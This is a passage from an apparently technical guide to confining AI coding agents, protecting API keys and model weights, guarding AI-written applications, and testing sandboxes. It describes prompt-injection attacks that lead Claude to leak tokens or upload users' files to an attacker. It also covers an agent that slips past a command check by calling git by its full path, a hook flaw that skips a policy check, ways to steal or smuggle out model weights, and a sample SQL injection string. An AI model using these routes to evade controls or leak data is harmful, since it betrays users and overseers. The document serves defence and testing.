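| Key for the model provider | Within reach of the code, unless a proxy holds it | Outside the code's reach |
| The agent's program, settings and log | The code may be able to change them | Protected, unless the user shares their folders |
| The harness's own file tools | Confined along with everything else | Have the user's full access, unless they also go through the sandbox |
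| Exceptions to the sandbox rules | Nothing inside can grant one | The harness may be able to grant one |
| If the sandbox fails to start | No agent | The agent can still respond and help find the fault |

Anthropic has moved from the first column to the second in two products. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one of them, a hosted service that at first kept the harness, the log, the model's code and access tokens in one container. To steal the tokens, an attacker only needed an injected instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic moved the harness out, so a container now starts only when the model needs to run something. This also cut the typical wait for the first word of a response by about 60%.

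Anthropic originally ran the whole agent in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent out, and says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. However, it also moved out local MCP servers, which now run on the user's computer like any other installed software. The virtual machine therefore no longer limits what a hostile instruction can do if it reaches one of these servers.

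It is usually better to keep the agent outside the sandbox, provided its own tools can't bypass the sandbox. Willison's instructions for the coding agent Pi include an option that switches off its built-in tools, which would otherwise work directly on the laptop's files. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* also recommends keeping the agent outside, so that approvals, billing and audit logs stay on trusted machines. It describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes.

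### Letting code use a key it cannot read

Code in the sandbox often needs to use services that require a key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, point out that an agent holding such a key can reveal it as well as use it. A credential proxy separates the two. Suppose a later version of the spreadsheet job gets its exchange rates from a paid service:

1. The user stores the service's key on the laptop, outside the sandbox, and approves it for that service's address only.
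2. The sandbox starts with a meaningless placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The script sends its request with the placeholder.
4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.
5. The script receives the exchange rates.

Willison describes this method in Deno Sandbox, a hosted service. If a hijacked script uploads all its environment variables, the attacker gets only the placeholder. To replace the placeholder with the real credential, the proxy has to alter the request before encryption or decrypt it first. The proxy can therefore read everything the script sends to the service that accepts the credential, so it needs careful protection too.

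Docker keeps keys in the computer's password store and has users approve separately where each key may be sent. An audit of the healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* found keys scattered across start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that every user could read. The system now gives each agent a second container that holds its keys, so the agent's own container needs none. The second container also limits the rate, destination and size of the agent's requests.

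*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar design with 16 probes. Code in the sandbox made a successful authenticated request to GitHub, but a search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for keys found no secret. This is good evidence that the key stayed hidden, but the code might still be able to do harm with it.

Anthropic's hosted service sets up a Git repository's token when the sandbox starts, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. In an ordinary Git setup, a token stored this way would be in a file that the agent's code can read, and Anthropic does not explain how it prevents this.

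A proxy that adds keys lets the code do whatever those keys allow. *Your sandbox confines the process, not the token* (2026), from Norway's welfare agency, Nav, describes an agent that merges its own unreviewed work into a project's main branch. The agent uses a permitted program, a permitted connection and a valid token, so no sandbox rule applies. Nav's sandbox blocks about 60 GitHub commands that need a human decision, but an agent can avoid this check by calling the real Git program by its full path. Nav therefore relies on GitHub's branch protection to stop an agent that bypasses the check.

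A proxy that checks only a request's destination can also let data out under somebody else's key. Outside researchers reported an attack on Claude Cowork in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the product has to contact Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token.

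The proxy should therefore check the action as well as the address. For the exchange rates, it could allow only requests that read them, remove any other key the script supplies, and set a daily limit so that a hijacked script can't run up a large bill. If a service can issue new keys, the proxy should also block requests for them, or the script could get a key from the response. Jin and colleagues go further by replacing general web access with a few narrow actions that a trusted program performs for the agent. They describe a prototype and a plan for testing it.

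Even without these checks, the proxy limits how long an attack can last, because a hijacked script loses access when its sandbox closes. A thief who copied the key itself could use it from anywhere until somebody cancelled it.

### Keeping the weights in

Unlike a key, the weights never need to be available to the agent's code, even through a proxy. The company should put them on a server that only answers requests to the model, and run the agent's commands on another machine. If a script then exploits a kernel flaw to take over the machine it runs on, the weights won't be there.

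On the model's server, the serving program should have its own user account, and only that account should be able to read the weight file. It doesn't need write access, because a separate account can install new versions. Without write access, an attacker who takes over the serving program can't replace the stored model with an altered one, but can still read the weights, because the program has to load them. The remaining defence is to limit how much data leaves the server.

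This works because weights are large. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and a firewall on another machine caps the server's outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes per second. That is enough for roughly 25,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. Copying the weights would take:

140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 1,400,000 seconds ≈ 16.2 days

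The delay gives defenders time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this with a fixed probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table assumes a 5% chance of detection per day:

| What the attacker copies | Size | Time at the cap | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
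| Full weights | 140 gigabytes | 16.2 days | 44% |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 35 gigabytes | 4.1 days | 81% |
| A small add-on file from the company's own training | 200 megabytes | 33 minutes | Over 99% |
| A file of keys | 2 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | Practically 100% |

Compression helps the attacker by shrinking the file to be stolen, and the attacker may accept a slightly worse copy of the model. The third row matters for a company that starts from a public model, because the add-on may be the only part worth stealing. The cap is useless for keys, because making the two-kilobyte file take a day to leave would require a limit of one byte every 43 seconds, and the server could no longer answer anyone. Small secrets need controls that stop code from reading them or block the code's route out, such as forced egress.

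The cap also has to cover all the servers together. If ten servers hold the weights and each has its own limit, an attacker who controls all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 1.6 days.

These times assume that the attacker can use the full capacity. If a filter allows only ordinary-looking text to leave, the attacker has to hide the weights inside answers. If 1% of the outgoing data can carry hidden content, the full weights take 1,620 days to leave, or almost four and a half years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies the defender's two main advantages as the size of the weights and the predictability of the model's output. The attacker's main advantage is heavy legitimate traffic, because a popular service needs a higher cap, which allows more outgoing data in which to hide the weights.

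### Theft through permitted access

An outsider can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. A million answers of two kilobytes each total two gigabytes, which the server could send in less than six hours under the same cap. The server makes no forbidden system call, because it is meant to send answers. The company can limit how much each customer may ask and look for unusual patterns of questions, but these controls apply to customer accounts, not to running code.

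An employee who moves weights between servers also has permission to read them. If that employee copies the file to a laptop, the firewall's rules allow every step until the data reaches a restricted connection, and someone who can remove the disk doesn't need the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes theft through a developer's laptop and theft of the hardware from its scope. A company can make insider theft harder by giving fewer people access, requiring two people to approve each copy, and locking up the machines.

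## Protecting AI-written applications in service

An application that customers use needs different protection than an agent's script does. The company trusts the application's code, and the attacker is an outsider who sends it web requests. The danger is a flaw that nobody noticed, so it matters how often AI-generated code contains one.

### How often AI-generated code is flawed

Measured rates run from about 12% to about 70%, largely because the studies measure different things.

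Veracode, a company that sells application-security testing, gives models short coding tasks with both a secure and an insecure solution. In 2025 it tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks, and they chose the insecure solution 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) adds 11 newer models and reports almost the same result, an average pass rate of 56%. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of the tasks. Pass rates hardly differed between large and small models, or between general models and those built for coding (Veracode, 2026).

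The 44% failure rate comes from a vendor's tests, which cover only four kinds of weakness and use tasks chosen for their risk, so it does not apply to all the code that models write. Results also vary widely between the four kinds. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that models passed only 15% of the tests for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets one visitor's text run as code in another visitor's browser.

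*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a harder test, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the code around each vulnerability and had an agent write it again. They set three tasks for each one: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

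The six agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks where the code both worked and resisted the attack, at only 25.1%. Since its share of working code falls within the range for the six agents, between 66% and 73% of its working solutions were insecure. A similar benchmark, SecureVibeBench, has 105 tasks based on old flaws in C and C++ projects. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best combination of agent and model on that benchmark wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

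Both benchmarks start from places where programmers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured flaws that needed large repairs in large projects. AI-written code for a simple web page should have fewer flaws. At the other extreme, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had credited to AI tools. The analysis found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. But many of those files probably did nothing risky, and automated detection both misses flaws and raises false alarms.

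Insecure code already in a project can also make an agent's new code worse, for example when the agent that wrote the flawed sales page later adds a customer page. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the nearby code. On 96 web tasks, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no neighbouring applications.

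The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. Across 20 pairs of tasks, agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it.

### How RASP works

A company can guard a flawed application from outside with a WAF or from inside with RASP. Neither requires anyone to have found the flaw. RASP typically works in three steps:

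1. **Instrumentation.** RASP wraps the application's sensitive functions, such as those that query a database, open a file or start a program, so that each call goes through a check first. In languages such as Java it does this by modifying the code as the runtime loads it, and nobody has to rewrite the application.
2. **Tracking.** RASP marks text that came from a visitor and carries the mark over to anything built from that text. On the sales page, the mark passes from `request.args` to `region` and then to one part of `query`. A scanner with data-flow analysis follows the same path, but it has to reason about every possible input, whereas RASP has the actual one.
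3. **Decision.** When the application calls `db.execute`, RASP parses the finished query. If the marked text is still a single value, the call goes ahead. If the text has become part of the query's instructions, RASP blocks the call or, in a log-only mode, records it.

Some products rely less on tracking. TechTarget's *WAF vs. RASP for web app security* describes an engine that builds a syntax tree of the query the code is meant to produce and compares it with the query about to run.

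### One injection, two views

The sales page pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks. An honest visitor types `North`, and an attacker types `1' OR '1'='1`. The end of the query then looks like this:

```
honest:  WHERE region = 'North'
attack:  WHERE region = '1' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the value early, and the rest becomes a new condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns sales for every region. With a longer fragment, the attacker could fetch the customer table too.

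The WAF receives only the request, in which the browser has encoded the text as `region=1%27%20OR%20%271%27%3D%271`. It decodes the text and compares it with a list of known attack patterns, without information about what the application will do with it. RASP checks the finished query, where the extra `OR` is visible whatever the attacker wrote after it.

| What the visitor types | WAF, checking the request | RASP, checking the finished query |
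|---|---|---|
| `North` | No pattern matches, so it allows the request | One value, so it allows the query |
| `1' OR '1'='1` | A common pattern matches, so it blocks | A new condition, so it blocks |
| `1' OR 2>1--` | Misses the attack unless another rule covers comparisons | A new condition, so it blocks |
| `Côte d'Ivoire` | Depends on how strict the rule about quotation marks is | Text outside the value, so it blocks |
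| `1' OR '1'='1`, on a page with a parameterised query | Blocks, although the text can do no harm | The text is only a value, so it allows the query |

The fourth row looks like a false block, but it makes no difference to the visitor because the apostrophe breaks the query and the database would have rejected it anyway. The page needs repair with or without the block. In the last row, the WAF blocks a legitimate request, which could happen on a help forum when a colleague asks what that line of text means.

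A WAF is still easier to adopt than RASP. One WAF can protect many applications without changing their code, and free versions exist. TechTarget describes RASP as mainly a commercial product that slows the application somewhat and gives its operators another component to maintain.

TechTarget also expects RASP to produce fewer false blocks than a WAF, which fits the example, but it gives no measurements of detection, false blocks or slowdown. The slowdown will depend on the application because RASP checks each sensitive call, so a page that makes 200 small database queries needs 200 checks. A company should measure RASP on its own application before relying on a vendor's percentages.

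### Flaws that RASP misses

RASP can detect an injected condition because it changes the structure of the query, but many flaws leave that structure unchanged. Suppose each sales manager should be able to look up only one region, but the agent never added that restriction. If a manager from the south types `North`, the query has its usual structure and RASP allows it. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, so RASP is weakest against one of the kinds of flaw that agents are most likely to leave behind.

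RASP also has poor support for C and C++, according to TechTarget, so it can't be used against many memory-safety flaws like those in Sun and colleagues' second experiment.

RASP's tracking may lose the mark on a visitor's text if the application stores the text in the database and pastes it into another query a week later. RASP can also wrongly block queries that visitors are supposed to change. For example, a reporting tool that lets analysts write their own conditions would set off the check every time.

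RASP runs in the same process as the application, and hostile code can easily reach protections in its own process, as happened with cut-down interpreters. This is less serious for a trusted application, because an outsider can at first send it only data. But if an attacker manages to run code in the process, that code may be able to switch RASP off. The application should therefore also run in a sandbox that limits it to its own files and database.

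### Flaws underneath the application

An AI-written application depends on a language runtime, a kernel and often other services, any of which may have flaws too. Suppose the sales page uses Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java, to find customers by name. On 17 November 2026 the security company Calif disclosed a flaw in OpenJDK, the most widely used version of Java. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) describes it as a memory-corruption flaw in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. An attacker might use it to run code on the server or read its memory.

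Attackers were exploiting Java4Shell within a day of its publication, if not earlier, according to Cisco, as reported in KBY Technologies' *Shirudo*. Java's maintainers had a patch, but installing it means restarting the service, and a company may want to test it first. Protecting the service in the meantime is difficult, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Linux patches can take weeks*, because an attack and a normal request may use the same Linux operation, so blocking the operation altogether could take the service offline.

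Cisco and OpenAI released Shirudo on 23 November 2026 to cover this interval. The name is Japanese for "shield", their word for a small program that an operator adds to a running system to deal with one known flaw. According to Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, a shield can block the path the flaw needs, replace the faulty code with corrected code, or record signs of an attack.

Isovalent, which is part of Cisco, built Tetragon, an open-source tool released in 2022 that uses eBPF to monitor Linux systems and enforce rules on them. People configure Tetragon in a policy language. Isovalent rewrote it as Shirudo so that AI agents could write protections directly as code.

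For the Elasticsearch server, the work would go roughly like this:

1. An agent reads the announcement of the flaw and finds which of the company's machines it affects.
2. The agent writes a shield and tests it against the exploit and against ordinary requests.
3. The shield runs on the live service in observe-only mode.
4. An operator reviews the results, approves the shield and signs it cryptographically.
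5. The server downloads the shield, checks the signature and loads it.
6. The server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, records that the shield is active. An operator can later check this record against the shields the company sent out.
7. The operator removes the shield after installing the patch.

The third step matters because a laboratory test cannot include everything customers send. If the shield would have refused some legitimate customer searches, the operator finds out before anyone loses service.

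In the fifth step, the server fetches shields itself, so it needs no open port through which an attacker could push one. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) say in *shirudo* that the system also seals its files and accepts only signed eBPF programs, to prevent tampering even from an administrator's account. Without the signing requirement, an attacker with administrator rights could load their own eBPF programs.

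### The Java4Shell test

The main evidence for Shirudo is one controlled test by its makers. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, generated a shield that blocked a Java4Shell exploit attempt against a running Elasticsearch service without restarting it. According to Zorz, the shield added an input check to Java's Base64 decoder. Cisco also reports blocking attempts to exploit a PHP flaw, according to Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026).

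The test shows that a model can write a shield that works against a real exploit. However, the makers chose the flaw, the exploit and the conditions, and one success does not show how often a generated shield would be correct. It also does not show how much the shield slows a busy server or whether a different version of the exploit would get through. An overly strict input check could stop the attack but also reject customers' uploads, so a count of the legitimate requests that passed would make the result more informative.

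Java4Shell was also a fairly convenient case. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, judges the flaw real but comparatively hard to exploit, and Calif lists Elasticsearch among the programs that an attacker can take over only after logging in. The flaw affects only certain processors, and Owen (2026), in *What the Java4Shell flaw means for your Java servers*, describes a Java setting that already offered a stopgap by turning off the faulty decoder. Java normally reads such settings when it starts, so the shield's main advantage is that the service can keep running.

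Even that advantage may need preparation. According to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026), Shirudo can alter an application's bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, where eBPF is unsuitable. The test shield seems to have worked this way, which makes it closer to RASP than to a kernel rule. But Bisi (2026) writes in *Shirudo* that Java programs load such shields at startup, if configured to do so. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the team had set up the test's Java process for shields in advance. An operator who wants this protection should find out, before the next flaw appears, whether Java programs need that setup.

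Most companies cannot use Shirudo yet because it is a pre-release version that needs a TPM 2.0 chip and a Linux kernel with Shirudo's patches. Bisi, who works in cloud security, had tried it only in Isovalent's online lab.

### When the rule is AI-generated code

A shield is also a program written by a model, and it runs in the kernel or inside the application it protects. A faulty shield could disrupt every server that loads it, which is more damage than a faulty script in a sandbox can do to the folder it is allowed to write to.

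Shirudo's technical checks deal with only part of this risk. Before an eBPF shield runs, the kernel verifies that it will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't. A shield that refused every customer's request could still pass, because the kernel does not check whether the shield's rule is right. The signature proves who approved the shield and that nobody has changed it since, and the TPM record proves that the server loaded it. Checking that it blocks the right requests is left to the tests and the operator. The kernel does not verify Java shields, since they change bytecode outside the kernel.

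A second model could review each shield. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in flawed code the agents had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Such a review takes few resources and is worth having, but it would have missed about three in ten of those flaws. Reviewers may do better on shields, which are far shorter than most of the code in that study. A shield's small size also brings it closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify a security mechanism completely.

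Shirudo's developers chose code over a policy language because they think languages designed for people hold agents back. Isovalent argues that agents can absorb far more detail than a person can and need to respond at machine speed. However, a policy language limits what a mistaken rule can do, and a person can read "refuse this input" more easily than a program that does the same thing. If a person has to approve every shield, the review may take up the time the agent saved by writing it. Shields that only refuse something are easier to judge than shields that replace code, so an operator could allow the former by default and require a second reviewer for the latter.

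The number of shields may become a problem too. KBY Technologies cites an estimate of more than 100,000 software flaws reported in 2026. A company that needed shields for 1% of them would approve more than 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Operators might pay less attention as the requests pile up, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts, but each decision about a shield would have much larger consequences.

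The signing key needs the strictest protection, because whoever holds it can run code on every protected server. The agent that writes the shields reads announcements and source code from the internet, which might contain hidden instructions. It should therefore have no access to the key, not even through a service that signs whatever it submits. Frontier describes the separation between generating a shield and authorising it as an important part of the design, because a company can then let a model draft defences without letting it change the kernel.

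### Why the patch is still necessary

A shield blocks one way of reaching a flaw but does not fix it. Another library might call the faulty decoder by a path the shield does not cover, or an attacker might find an input that passes the check. An update to the application can also move the function the shield depends on.

A simple calculation shows how much time a shield can buy. Suppose attacks arrive at a steady rate, the patch takes 21 days to install, and a shield takes one day and stops 90% of attacks. The table converts each choice into the equivalent number of days without any protection:

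| Choice | Calculation | Equivalent days unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch after 21 days, no shield | 21 | 21 |
| Shield after 1 day, patch after 21 | 1 + 20 × 0.1 | 3 |
| Shield after 1 day, no patch for a year | 1 + 364 × 0.1 | 37.4 |

With these figures, the shield cuts exposure by 86% if the patch follows on time. If the company delays the patch for a year because it has the shield, it ends up worse off than with no shield. The exposure in the third row could be even higher in practice, because attackers have a year to look for a way around the shield. Each shield should therefore have an expiry date and a named person responsible for the patch.

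A flaw in the company's own AI-written code rarely takes that long to fix. An agent can replace the sales page's query with a parameterised one in minutes, and the application's tests can confirm that the page still works. The company should replace the old query even though RASP may well stop every attack on it, because the next agent that works on the project may copy that query.

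## Testing the firewall and counting its cost

A sandbox profile, a microVM or a shield doesn't protect a system if it isn't running or its rules contain a mistake, and neither fault is visible during normal work. An operator therefore has to test a control before relying on it. The operator also has to measure how often it interrupts legitimate work.

### An acceptance procedure

For the spreadsheet job, the administrator could test the firewall in four steps:

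1. **Prove that enforcement is on.** A test script tries to open a fake credentials file. The firewall must refuse and log the refusal, or the test stops there, as in the guardscope study. The administrator also runs the script once without the firewall to confirm that it can open the file. Otherwise a misspelled file name would look like a successful block.
2. **Run a fixed set of actions.** Some must succeed and others must fail.
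3. **Compare the firewall's log with an independent record.** This could come from a separate kernel sensor or from a test server that records incoming connections.
4. **Repeat after every update.** This includes updates to the rules, the kernel and the agent as well as the firewall.

The fixed set might include these actions:

| Action | Expected result | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read `q3.xlsx` and write a summary to `sales/out` | Allowed | The summary exists and its totals are correct |
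| Open the fake credentials file through a link in `sales` | Refused | The kernel record shows a failed attempt |
| Delete `q3.xlsx` | Refused | The file is unchanged |
| Start a shell | Refused | The kernel record shows no new shell |
| Connect to the company's test server | Refused | The server received nothing |
| Use 2 gigabytes of memory | Stopped | The kernel record shows that the process ended |

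*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) automates similar checks in Boundary-Bench, a tool that tests coding agents under security restrictions. Before each run, some probes attempt forbidden actions directly, and others try to get around the rules with nested shells, numeric network addresses or child processes. A third group confirms that permitted actions still work, since a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the first two groups. If a required probe fails, the tool discards the sandbox and starts a new one.

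An acceptance test can be small if its makers claim only what it checks. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents' memory, reports three isolation tests. They confirmed that the agent's container still worked but could not read the answer files or a planted file. The paper makes no claim of network isolation, because the container needed a connection to the model.

### Checking the log against a second record

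*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example of a fault that ordinary tests miss. Shaw built Oathpost, a control that applies one policy at four places: a wrapper inside the agent's program, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a hook in a coding agent. A test program sent the same actions through all four and compared the decisions, the audit log, the requests that reached the policy service, and whether the tool behind the control ran.

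Results from the other three places matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons, but the hook had one defect. The policy limited a search tool to 100 results. If a call set the number of results to 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook failed to convert that number to text while measuring the call's size. It then treated the call as too large without checking it against the policy.

If a session was set to refuse actions when no decision was available, the hook blocked the call but recorded no decision. If it was set to let such actions continue, which is Oathpost's default, the hook gave no verdict and added one to a count of missing records. The call could then run if the coding agent's own permission system allowed it. An agent could therefore avoid the policy by putting one very large number in any call.

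This defect appeared only when Shaw added 1,360 generated cases with unusual values to the hand-written tests, so a fixed test set should include some of those generated cases.

Comparing decisions alone can also miss faults. Shaw deliberately broke the connection to the policy service by removing the arguments from each call. In 97 of 217 cases the outcome stayed the same because the current rules did not depend on the missing arguments, and only the recorded request revealed the fault. Any rule added later about those arguments would have had no effect.

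Testers can also introduce faults deliberately to measure how good a test set is. Shaw made 149 small changes, one at a time, to the source code of the gateway, proxy and hook, and the tests detected 76. Some of the other 73 were harmless, but one would have made the gateway stop reporting whose authority an agent was acting under. An administrator can do a simpler version by deleting one rule from a copy of the policy and checking that a test then fails.

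### SandboxEval

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) provide 51 ready-made tests for systems that run untrusted code. They tried the tests on an installation of Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems, which runs such code under gVisor and blocks its outside connections.

| Category | Tests | What the code attempted | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Read details of the processor, network, users and environment variables | Read most of them, but not sensors, other users or their processes |
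| Folders and file details | 9 | List folders, owners and permissions | Succeeded inside the container |
| Changes to files | 17 | Create, alter, delete and run files, or change their permissions | Could write only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
| Outside communication | 8 | Contact websites, send messages and use cloud storage | All refused |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Fill the disk, gain administrator rights or shut the system down | All refused |

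A successful action isn't always a problem, since a program may need to know the time zone or the type of processor. But the environment variables included keys, so Dyff's developers reviewed which variables the container needed. On an ordinary research laptop, all the communication tests succeeded, and so did the attempts to shut the machine down.

Rabin and colleagues replaced the riskiest actions with safer substitutes, such as checking whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it. This is sensible on a machine that might be badly configured, but another control could still block the real action even if the code has permission. On a disposable machine, the administrator should perform the real action.

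A broken test can also be scored as a successful block, because SandboxEval counts an action as denied if the code does not return the expected result. The laptop run partly guards against this, because the communication tests worked there. None of the 51 tests attacks a flaw in the kernel or in gVisor, so a good result is little evidence of protection against code that can find such flaws.

### How much a clean result proves

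Suppose the administrator tries 300 independent forbidden actions of one kind, such as different ways of reading a protected file, and the firewall refuses them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If no test produces a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is approximately three divided by the number of tests. So showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in 300 tests would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

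The calculation requires tests that are independent and resemble the actions the firewall will handle later. Trying the same command 300 times against a fixed rule counts as one test. Three hundred attempts to read files provide no evidence about how the firewall handles network connections.

An adaptive attacker breaks the second condition by looking for the actions that get through. Of the 352 test cases that Oathpost's hook could handle, five (1.4%) never reached the policy check. Someone who knew about this defect could avoid the check every time. Even without that knowledge, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts against a firewall with a 1% miss rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

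Published tests often use a weaker opponent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests a policy check on agents' tool calls against an adversary that is not told the policy or how the check works. An attacker who sets out to defeat the control is a harder test, as Tether's early versions showed.

A company should therefore give its testers the policy, the source code and enough time to study both. Their report should describe the effort, such as "two specialists found no bypass in ten days". Reporting a percentage would suggest that future attackers will choose their methods at random.

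### The price of false blocks

Suppose agents at a company perform 10,000 legitimate actions a day and the firewall wrongly refuses 0.1% of them:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 interruptions a day

If each of the day's ten false blocks takes five minutes to sort out, the company loses 50 minutes a day. At a false-block rate of 0.1% per action, a task with 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.999^200), so about nine of the day's 50 tasks would be interrupted. This assumes that false blocks occur at random. In practice, one bad rule may cause many of them, and fixing that rule can then remove all of those.

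False blocks also affect how people treat real warnings. If the company faces one attack a month, staff will deal with about 300 false blocks for each attack. They may start approving requests without reading them, exempt whole programs from the sandbox, or turn it off.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security advice, reports in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let agents run with automatic approval. It gives no figure and does not establish that interruptions are the cause, but that explanation fits Anthropic's findings about permission prompts. An administrator should therefore count exemptions and unsandboxed sessions as well as refusals, because a low number of false blocks means little if half the staff have switched the firewall off.

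Agents also spend time and money on getting around restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks. Their strictest policy removed administrator rights, made system files read-only and limited the network to a list of permitted sites. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run:

| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in average cost |
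|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, the average success rate still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refused connections, as the agents kept trying.

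On one task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded as often as before, but its typical cost nearly tripled because it had to build or find substitutes for things it could not reach. Counting refusals would not reveal this increase. At least some of the refusals were correct, because the policy was meant to forbid those actions, but Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much security the policy added. The results give a company reason to run its usual tasks with and without the firewall and compare success, time and model costs.

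### Tencent's move to gVisor

A sandbox can also break legitimate work if it lacks a feature a program needs. The Chinese technology company Tencent faced this problem when it chose gVisor for training coding agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that the company now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day.

Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks under two runtimes, an ordinary container (runc) and gVisor. They looked for cases that failed only under gVisor, fixed what they could and ran the comparison again. The table shows the share of cases that passed in four of the collections and overall:

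| Collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

About 13% of the cases failed even in the ordinary container. Without that comparison, the engineers might have blamed gVisor for these failures. AI agents read the logs and source code to suggest why results differed, and engineers reviewed more than 100 representative cases.

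Some faults were in gVisor. It handled one system call incorrectly, which made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. After the fix, this fell to zero. gVisor also lacked a system call for copying part of a file. Other failures occurred under gVisor but had a different cause. One Android build often failed under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs in the ordinary container, because one part of the build deleted a folder while another was writing to it. Splitting the command in two solved the problem.

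Tan and colleagues conclude that the move to gVisor causes almost no loss of correctness. The overall rates support this, but they combine gains in one collection with losses in another. After the fixes, about 65 fewer Multi-SWE-RL cases still passed under gVisor than in the ordinary container, while about 49 more Multi-SWE-bench cases passed. Unreliable tests probably explain much of the difference. A better measure would be the number of cases that reliably pass in the ordinary container and fail under gVisor, which Tan and colleagues do not report. They also give no overall figures for speed or cost, and they tested compatibility, not resistance to attack.

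An operator planning a similar move can use the same method on a smaller scale by running the company's existing test suites several times under each runtime before investigating any failure as a sandbox fault.

### What official guidance asks for

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. They recommend isolating agents, denying them write access to logs and restricting them to approved tools and versions. They also say that agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and that organisations should test agents with simulated attacks. The advice on isolation and simulated attacks does not set a pass mark, so each organisation has to decide what miss rate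 it will accept.

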